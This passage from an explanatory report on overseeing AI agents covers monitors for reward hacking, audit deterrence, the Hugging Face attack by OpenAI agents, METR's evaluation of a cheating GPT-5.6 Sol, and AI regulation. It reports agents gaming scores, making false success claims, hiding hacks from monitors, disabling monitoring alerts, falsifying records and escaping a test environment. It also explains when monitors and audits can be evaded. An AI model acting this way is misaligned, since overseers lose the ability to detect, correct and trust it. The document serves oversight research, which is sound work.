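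On Terminal-Wrench, a collection of hacked computer tasks, removing the agent's text had a much larger effect. Belenky and colleagues report that AI judges caught 82 per cent of hacks with the text and 44 per cent without it, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate in both cases. That comparison exaggerates the value of reasoning, because the judges who saw the text could also read the prompt that had told the agents to hack. With that prompt removed and the agents' explicit references to hacking reworded, the judges caught 62 per cent. The remaining fall, from 62 to 44 per cent, also reflects the removal of everything else the agents wrote, whereas METR hid only the reasoning.

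Monitors detect reward hacking poorly when they see only a model's reasoning and not its actions. In Quan and colleagues' test, Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUC of 0.977 with the full record, 0.950 without the reasoning and 0.645 with only the reasoning. A much smaller Qwen model did better without the reasoning, with its AUC rising from 0.779 to 0.849. A company should therefore test its own monitor with and without the reasoning, since including it can make a weak monitor less accurate.

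### Hacking or honest failure

An agent's score can exceed the quality of its work because of honest mistakes as well as reward hacking. Kezendirane built a small task to test whether monitors can tell the two apart. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders marked complete. It could inflate the score by marking unfinished orders complete or by removing difficult ones from the task. It could also mark an order complete after recording a wrong quantity by mistake. To determine which suspected manipulations had inflated the score, Kezendirane replayed each run with the manipulation undone and checked whether the score was lower.

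The table gives the results for 14 runs with attempted hacks and 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, broad definition of manipulation | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, list of two forbidden actions | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, broad definition | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Rewriting the prompt for the small Llama model mostly traded missed hacks for false alarms. The more capable model was better at separating hacks from non-hacks, but with only 14 hacks, the size of its advantage is uncertain. The two fixed rules did best, but Kezendirane had written them to match the definitions used for the labels, so they were almost certain to catch these hacks.

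Rules don't help with a hack that nobody has anticipated. Kezendirane scripted 30 further runs in which the agent raised its percentage by adding extra orders to the task and completing them. Gemini's instructions defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. It usually described the agent's actions correctly but flagged none of the runs. The small model flagged all 25 runs in the second batch and none of 25 similar-looking honest ones, but its explanations described actions that never happened. A correct flag is therefore weak evidence that a monitor has understood the case, and staff who rely on its explanation may look for the wrong thing.

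A related result may matter more for the support desk. Kezendirane cites a study by Advani (2026) of AI judges that had to detect when an agent falsely claimed success. No judge had an AUC above 0.65 on one set of tasks or above 0.54 on another, which is barely better than guessing. The judges relied on cues such as confident closing language instead of checking what had changed in the system. A support agent's confident false promise might therefore mislead the monitor as well as the customer.

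### Cheap detectors

In some systems, using a frontier model to read every session is too expensive, so several groups have tried cheaper methods. Belenky and colleagues trained a detector with 14 million parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. It caught 83 per cent of hacks with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for an AI judge given the same information. They estimate that the detector costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per session.

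The detector depends heavily on what the agent writes. Without that text, its detection rate fell to 8.5 per cent, and a version trained on actions alone reached only 23 per cent. The training data are another weakness. The hacks came from agents instructed to hack, and a model then rewrote their messages to hide this. The clean records were not rewritten, so the detector may have learned to recognise the style of the rewriting. Kezendirane also cites evidence that monitors trained on instructed hacks often miss hacks that arise without instruction during RL.

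Training a detector on one kind of hack can make it worse at detecting others. Quan and colleagues trained a small model on five of their six collections at a time and tested it on the one left out. Its AUC improved in five of the six cases but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 in the other.

Another way to save money is to run a cheap check first and a full audit only when the check finds something. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), this reduced the amount of text processed by 82 and 86 per cent in two simulated systems, with the same detections as auditing everything. The savings depend on a good rule for triggering the full audit. One such rule, which added up small suspicions, contributed eight detections and one false alarm on one set of records but two detections and five false alarms on another.

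Neither method helps if it reads sessions one at a time and the hack is visible only across many. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) identifies this as a general weakness of AI judges. One example is the support agent that leaves out the rating link for angry customers. The company can detect the pattern with a simple count of missing links by type of customer, if somebody thinks to do one.

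Comparing sessions over time can also reveal a pattern that looks normal in any one reply. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that auditors compare outputs from several stages of training instead of reading only the latest high-scoring ones. Its successful examples mostly involved repeated words and templates, which are easier to trace than a change in honesty.

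### How training against a monitor can spoil it

If a company penalises an agent in training for whatever its monitor flags, the monitor's verdict becomes part of the score, and therefore a proxy for good behaviour. Training can then reduce the penalty by making hacks rarer or by making them harder for the monitor to detect, and the score does not show which has happened.

Suppose a hack earns 1 point, a flag deducts 1 point, and honest work on a difficult task earns 0.3 points on average. A hack that the monitor always flags earns nothing, so training favours honest work. A hack that the monitor flags only one time in five earns 0.8 points on average, so training favours the hack. If both kinds of hack occur at the start, training removes the ones that the company could have found and strengthens the ones that the monitor usually misses.

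*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, warns about the risks of penalising a model's chain of thought. OpenTools summarises the finding as a risk that punishing "wrong thoughts" teaches a model to hide its intentions without correcting its behaviour. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to misbehaviour.

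In October 2026 Google reported that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). During the run, open discussion of hacking, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 per cent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

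If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Hacks that the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while those it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have shown a modest improvement while hacking got worse. It would still have been of some use, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end.

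In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacking. OpenAI did not report such a comparison for its three incidents. But the run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ in other training.

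The usual advice is to keep the monitor's verdicts on an agent's reasoning out of the reward and use them to find faults in the tasks and scoring. If the monitor flags agents for closing tickets without fixing anything, the company can change the requirements for closing a ticket. This preserves the monitor's ability to detect hacking better than penalising the agent does, but a company that releases whichever version of its agent triggers the fewest flags is still selecting partly for hacks that the monitor misses.

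Monitors can also hack their own rewards. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI auditor to question other models and uncover hidden faults. When they scored the auditor on how alarming its findings were, or on whether it identified a fault planted in the model, it learned to manufacture alarming results or to announce conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models without faults in the training, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms.

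### Checks that do not depend on the proxy

A company can also look for hacking without reading any logs by using held-out metrics, which measure results that its agent was never trained, selected or told to improve. Coding benchmarks often use hidden tests for this purpose. The support desk could automatically test the customer's line the day after each chat. If ratings rise and the share of working lines does not, the ratings have stopped tracking what the company wants.

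A gap of this kind does not show what caused it. Kezendirane describes a benchmark that compares coding agents' results on visible and hidden tests. Most of the gap came from honest failures to make the parts of a program work together. The gap is useful for the broadband company to know about either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Better training might help an agent that cannot diagnose a router, but an agent that skips the diagnosis to save time needs to be scored differently.

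Evaluators can estimate the effect of a suspected shortcut by blocking it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the evaluator Scale AI found that models were looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of those benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15 per cent. The fall is a rough measure of how much the shortcut had inflated the results, although blocking a site may also remove legitimate help.

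Delayed outcomes are useful because a customer may give five stars for a promised repair before discovering that the connection still doesn't work. The company could record whether customers get in touch again about the same fault within two weeks, or cancel within three months. These results arrive slowly, and customers also cancel for other reasons, such as moving house or finding a better price. The results also stop being an independent check if the company starts training on them. For example, an agent rewarded for a low rate of repeat contact might learn to discourage customers from getting in touch.

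People can also review a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not. If reviewers find no hack in 300 sessions, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Reviewers would need to find none in about 3,000 sessions for the company to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. They must also be able to recognise a hack, and to recognise a false promise they have to check the booking system.

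Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions gives a rough check on the monitor. In the earlier example, a monitor with a 98 per cent detection rate misses four hacks a month, or about one in 2,200 unflagged sessions. If it detected only half of the hacks, about one unflagged session in 89 would contain one. A sample of 500 would then contain five or six hacks, enough to reveal the problem. A sample of that size could not distinguish a 98 per cent detection rate from 95 per cent, because it would probably contain at most one hack in either case.

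Measuring the detection rate more precisely requires cases where it is already known whether the system hacked. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Roth and colleagues (2026) argue that inspecting records afterwards is an unreliable way to study hacking. They propose planting loopholes whose use a program can detect, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* does. The company could plant such loopholes in tasks with invented customers and count how many of the resulting hacks its monitor flags. This would measure detection only for hacks that use the kinds of loophole somebody thought to plant.

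The most direct way to test whether optimisation has made customers worse off is to compare them with customers who were excluded from it. The company could randomly assign 10 per cent of customers to an older version of the agent that it no longer retrains, and compare repeat contacts and cancellations between the groups. It would need about 6,500 chats in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 20 to 22 per cent. At a million chats a year, the smaller group would reach that number in less than a month.

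Like the experiments on social media feeds, this comparison misses effects that reach both groups. If customers tell one another that complaining brings a refund, those dealing with the older agent will complain more too. The comparison is also poor at detecting changes in rare harms. If one chat in 10,000 leads to a serious loss, the smaller group would have about ten such cases a year, and even if the rate doubled among the other customers, the increase would be hard to confirm.

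## Audits, penalties and law as limits on deployed systems

A monitor that flags a false promise changes nothing unless somebody acts on the flag. The broadband company can deduct points from its agent during training, and a regulator can fine the company. The threat of either penalty may also prevent misconduct that nobody has time to look for. Economists have long argued that inspections can be rare if penalties are high, which is how ticket checks on trains work. This argument is harder to apply to AI agents because they may be able to alter the records that the inspector reads.

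### When random audits deter

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies an agent that chooses between a permitted and a forbidden action, and how much effort to spend hiding the forbidden one. The paper proves that rare random audits make every type of agent prefer the permitted action if three conditions hold: evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn before it acts whether an audit will follow, and the company can set a penalty larger than the reward for the task.

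Suppose the support agent gains 1 point by closing a ticket with a false promise. When an auditor checks such a case, the evidence has survived half the time, and the company then deducts 20 points. The audit rate needed to deter the agent is

gain ÷ (chance that the evidence survives × penalty) = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 20) = 10 per cent.

If the company can only take back the point that the agent gained, the penalty is 1 and the formula gives an audit rate of 200 per cent. Even auditing every case would take only half a point from the agent on average, less than the point it gained, so no audit rate is enough.

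An agent can respond to audits by hiding its violations better. Suppose a violation earns 1 point, the penalty is 2 points, and an audit uncovers an unhidden violation 90 per cent of the time. Hiding the violation takes effort worth 0.3 points and cuts that chance to 10 per cent. If the company audits one case in ten, an unhidden violation earns 0.82 points on average after penalties and effort, and a hidden one earns 0.68. The agent therefore doesn't hide its violations, and auditors catch 9 per cent of them. If the company audits three cases in ten, the averages are 0.46 and 0.64, so the agent hides its violations and auditors catch only 3 per cent. The company has tripled its audits and violations are as common as before, but it reports two-thirds fewer of them. Gans and Holden prove that the catch rate among agents that continue to violate can fall in this way as auditing rises.

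A larger penalty would still deter hidden violations in this example, but with a penalty of 20 points, the company would have to audit 35 per cent of cases. If the agent can erase all the evidence and still gain overall, no penalty or audit rate will deter it, because auditors will find nothing to punish. Hiding a violation can also take little away from an AI agent's gain, since the company pays for the computing.

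An agent that can find out in advance which cases will be audited can avoid penalties altogether. Suppose it gains 1 point each time it breaks the rules, spends 0.05 points per case to find out whether that case will be audited, and breaks the rules only when it will not be. If the company audits 1 per cent of cases, the agent gains 0.94 points per case on average, however large the penalty. The company would have to audit 95 per cent of cases to remove this gain. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to this strategy.

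*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining random audits with audits triggered by a monitor, so that agents cannot behave well only when they expect an audit. For groups of agents, it suggests replaying an episode with some communication removed to see whether the agents still coordinate. The response should move from closer scrutiny to restricted communication to sanctions as the evidence gets stronger.

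### The Hugging Face attack and credit for stopping

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a security test that many of them could not solve honestly. The agents expected to be disqualified if caught, which meant they could lose no more than the credit for the task. Cheating on an impossible task was therefore never worse than stopping, and agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose. The grading method was also fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it.

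Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and that at least 96 records contained falsified actions. But the evidence of cheating mostly survived. All the falsified actions they noticed were small tests, and they found no agent that had erased the record of having first obtained the answer by cheating. They could not rule out subtler tampering.

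Evidence may not survive as well in a future case. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That month, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure (METR, 2026, *Updates*). On the support desk, this would mean storing chat logs and booking records where the agent has no write access.

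If a company cannot raise the penalty for cheating, it can lower the gain by giving points for reporting that a task cannot be done. For example, when the penalty is 1 point and the evidence survives half the time, the company could give 0.8 points for a ticket marked "cannot solve". A false promise would then earn only 0.2 points more, and auditing 40 per cent of cases would be enough. Without those 0.8 points, even auditing every case would not be enough.

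It is harder to give an agent a reason to stop once it has broken a rule. A low fine for confessed violations makes breaking the rule more attractive, but if the fine is high, nobody confesses. Gans and Holden show that leniency cannot solve this problem when the fine needed to deter violations is too high for agents to confess. A separate, larger penalty for continuing can solve it, provided that the agent would find it hard to continue without leaving evidence. The agents in the Hugging Face attack that thought they were already disqualified faced no such penalty.

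Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, notes that this is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. The theory assumes an agent that understands the odds of an audit and weighs them against its gains. The late o3 snapshot, whose honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, may come close to this. An agent that has only learned a narrow trick will not respond to a penalty announced in its instructions, and a deployed agent whose weights no longer change can respond only to penalties that it learned about in training or reads in its context. The theory can also underestimate the effect of small penalties. When Kouremetis warned models that cheating would mean automatic failure, they cheated much less, although the only penalty was failing the task. The warning also told them what counted as cheating, which may explain much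 of the reduction.

The simple formula leaves out the harm that severe penalties do when auditors mistakenly penalise honest work. If auditors wrongly condemn 5 per cent of the honest cases they check, an agent facing a 10 per cent audit rate and a 20-point penalty loses an average of 0.1 points per honest case. Cutting the audit rate to 1 per cent and raising the penalty to 200 points saves the auditors' time but leaves this loss unchanged. In training, these mistaken penalties could teach the agent to avoid difficult complaints, where honest work is most likely to look suspicious.

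### The terms of outside investigations

When a company is under suspicion, someone else has to audit it, and so far the company has usually set the terms. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 to spend two days working at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They received no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They interviewed nine researchers and got more data when they asked for it, but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems.

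The agreement listed seven questions. They covered which models took part, the models' instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. One disclosed redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the experimental model behind most of the attack.

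Critics objected that the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. They also pointed out that the investigators could not run the main model and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. These objections describe the terms fairly, but the report contained findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including details of the agents' deception. It is much stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, but much weaker than the findings of an inquiry with legal powers to demand documents.

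METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log all incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely. They would ask whether particular RL runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. They would need to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, which repeat training without the suspected data. Wijk and colleagues had interviews and most of the records, but no access to the models or the training data. A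 full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower one.

An inquiry after the event also comes too late to prevent it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It proposes evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo stands to benefit from this proposal, because it sells monitoring software and has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

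Access has improved somewhat since. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claims on METR's behalf, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future. By the time their review appeared, Anthropic had agreed to give METR researchers employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Longer access can also produce findings that a document review would miss. According to METR's list of updates, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system in 2026 and found several new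 vulnerabilities.

### An audit that could not produce a number

Cheating by a model can undermine an audit even when the auditor is willing, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

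| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for the wrong skill, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It still concluded, based instead on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not significantly ahead of others in software and research work.

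METR found the result somewhat reassuring because the misbehaviour was overt and OpenAI had detected and shared incidents of its own, which suggests that it would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. It may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them and not written it down.

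METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Laws that require monitoring and reports

Laws can require companies to do what they do only voluntarily under access agreements. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime and to report serious incidents. The Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover large developers of frontier models.

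| Law | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority, within 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | EU AI Office, without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
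| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control that causes injury | State Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The AI Act's monitoring duty comes closest to addressing pressure that builds up after release, since a provider that keeps checking a system could notice when its scores no longer reflect its results. But the duty has had little time to have any effect. The duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's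 power to fine their developers began a year later.

None of these laws fits the Hugging Face attack well. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that ran most of the agents. SB 53 covers a developer's internal use of its models, but it counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack meets these conditions. Even if it were reported, the public would see only an anonymised annual summary of the reports, starting in 2027.

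SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The published frameworks are weak evidence that the law changed behaviour, since METR had already collected such policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others in February 2025, before the law existed. The law adds possible penalties for companies that break their published promises.

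None of these rules would cover the broadband company's support agent, because customer service is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses and the company doesn't develop frontier models. But ordinary consumer law would apply to the agent's false promises. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot wrote. That remedy depends on a customer noticing the falsehood and complaining.

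### California's case against OpenAI

The most direct legal response to the Hugging Face attack uses older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

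According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, a subpoena revealed at least 53 incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. This still adds little knowledge, because the complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details and answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

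OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He also cited OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its strengthened safeguards. His claim about other laboratories is well supported, but it is a better reason to sue them too than to drop the case against OpenAI. The complaint's allegations remain unproven.

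The state wants a court order stopping the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any resulting profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents once per defendant, the fines would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every misled customer. By Gans and Holden's reasoning, surrendering profits cannot deter a company that expects to be caught only some of the time, because it loses no more than it gained. The court order would probably matter more, since it could require safeguards that OpenAI would otherwise be free to drop when they slowed it down.

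California Attorney General Rob Bonta's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. This is the main economic case for legal limits. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this test and could not have negotiated better safeguards. OpenAI announced most of its post-attack changes before Bonta sued, so those changes are not evidence that the suit works.

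### Limits on engagement ranking

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks they create, including how their recommendation systems contribute, and take reasonable measures against those risks. They must repeat the assessment every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect. Each platform must also pay for a yearly outside audit of its compliance and publish the audit and the risk assessment. Regulators can demand data, and approved researchers can apply for it. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

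Enforcement clearly changed a company's behaviour in one case. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, a version of its app that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction beforehand. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring it back in the EU.

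Removing a rewards scheme is easier than changing a feed that optimises engagement. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's main app also broke the law, because of its endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok might have to change the app's basic design. That goes much further than asking for a better risk assessment, because these features help increase engagement, which is what the feed is built to do.

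Another rule requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user. This may do little for existing users, since Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off X's algorithm had no measurable political effect on them. The option helps people who want a different feed, but only if they change their settings.

### Limits on pricing software

Under competition law, it has been easier to restrict the data that pricing software uses than the objective it optimises. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 because its software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to their competitors. Under the settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent, and may train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. It must also redesign features that discouraged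 landlords from lowering rents and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing.

The software can still search for the most profitable rent, but with less information about rivals' plans. A monitor can check this limit more easily than the software's purpose, because data use leaves records. New York went further in 2025 and banned software that coordinates rents among landlords. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms in any industry if two or more businesses use them and they draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring others to adopt its prices.

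These rules would not cover the simulated sellers of Calvano and colleagues, which kept prices high using only public prices and no agreement. American law against price-fixing requires an agreement, so a court might find nothing to prohibit. A regulator could instead limit how fast or how often a petrol station may change its prices. This would make it harder for stations to punish a rival's price cut quickly, but it could also slow honest price cuts. A before-and-after study like the one Assad and colleagues made of German petrol stations could test whether the RealPage settlement lowers rents.

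### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have limited automated systems for decades without judging their goals. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. If the index falls 20 per cent, trading stops for the rest of the day. Similar limits for single shares followed the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

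A US rule requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange, and to block orders that exceed a preset financial limit or look like mistakes. The rule prevents losses only if these checks work. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the firm's controls were inadequate and fined it $12 million in the first case under the rule.

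A circuit breaker reliably stops trading, but it is less clear whether the pause calms people. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended it. Many observers concluded that investors had rushed to sell before the market closed, although prices might have fallen anyway. Because the two thresholds were so close, a market that reached the first was likely to reach the second.

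A support desk could use the same idea to catch improper refunds that per-chat limits miss. Suppose the company handles about 2,740 chats a day, usually refunds £2,000 in total, and pauses the refund tool at £6,000. If the agent starts adding an improper £10 refund to 15 per cent of chats, each refund is below the £30 per-chat limit, but the daily total reaches about £6,100 and the tool stops, even if nobody knows why the agent did it. The company should fix the threshold in advance instead of tying it to last month's average, because otherwise a slow rise in refunds will raise the threshold too. The daily limit also does nothing about false promises, which cost the company nothing on the day they are made.

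For agents in a sealed test environment, the natural threshold for connections to outside systems is zero, so any such connection could automatically stop the run until a person had investigated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out roughly 17,600 actions there over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The rule could not have relied on staff to recognise the danger, because OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warnings and let the evaluation continue.

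### Cost, gaming and who pays the auditor

Few companies could afford to investigate every incident as thoroughly as the Hugging Face attack. According to Hall and Thompson, the records of that attack were so long that OpenAI raised the investigators' limit on AI use from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. But most cases are far smaller, and audits can deter without covering every case. If checking a support chat against the booking system takes ten minutes, a random audit of 300 chats a month takes 50 hours. Costs grow mainly when investigators have to reconstruct what many agents did together, so companies can save money by keeping better records and stopping incidents sooner.

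A deeper objection is that a successful audit becomes a new proxy. Goodhart's law applies to audits of AI companies as much as to the university audits Strathern studied. A platform can learn to write risk assessments that satisfy its auditor, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until it passes a known test. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models the same problem for agents penalised when a monitor catches them cheating. The penalty restores honest effort on tasks the agent knows it can solve, but on tasks it is not confident it can solve, the agent can switch from open to hidden cheating unless the monitor rarely misses the hidden kind.

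The paper compares this to resistance to antibiotics or pesticides, which people can slow by using several controls at once. It also suggests rewarding agents for reporting problems where a penalty is unavoidable. For a company, the equivalent would be to combine random audits with held-out metrics, such as whether customers' lines still work a week later. Auditors can also change their questions without notice. These measures don't stop companies from working towards the audit, but they make doing the job properly a more reliable way to pass.

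The last objection is that auditors depend on the companies they audit. The Digital Services Act makes platforms pay their auditors, but the fee may not depend on the result, an auditor may not have sold the platform other related services in the previous year, and the same firm may not continue for more than ten years. METR refuses payment for its independent assessments, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments. It still depends on companies for access, so refusing their money removes only part of the conflict.

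*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this point. It reports an experiment on 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. A regulator could assign AI auditors in the same way and pay them from a levy on developers. Repeating the measurements would be harder than at a chimney, where a second team can use its own gauge, because a second team of AI auditors can read a company's records only if the company has kept them intact and the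 law gives the team access.
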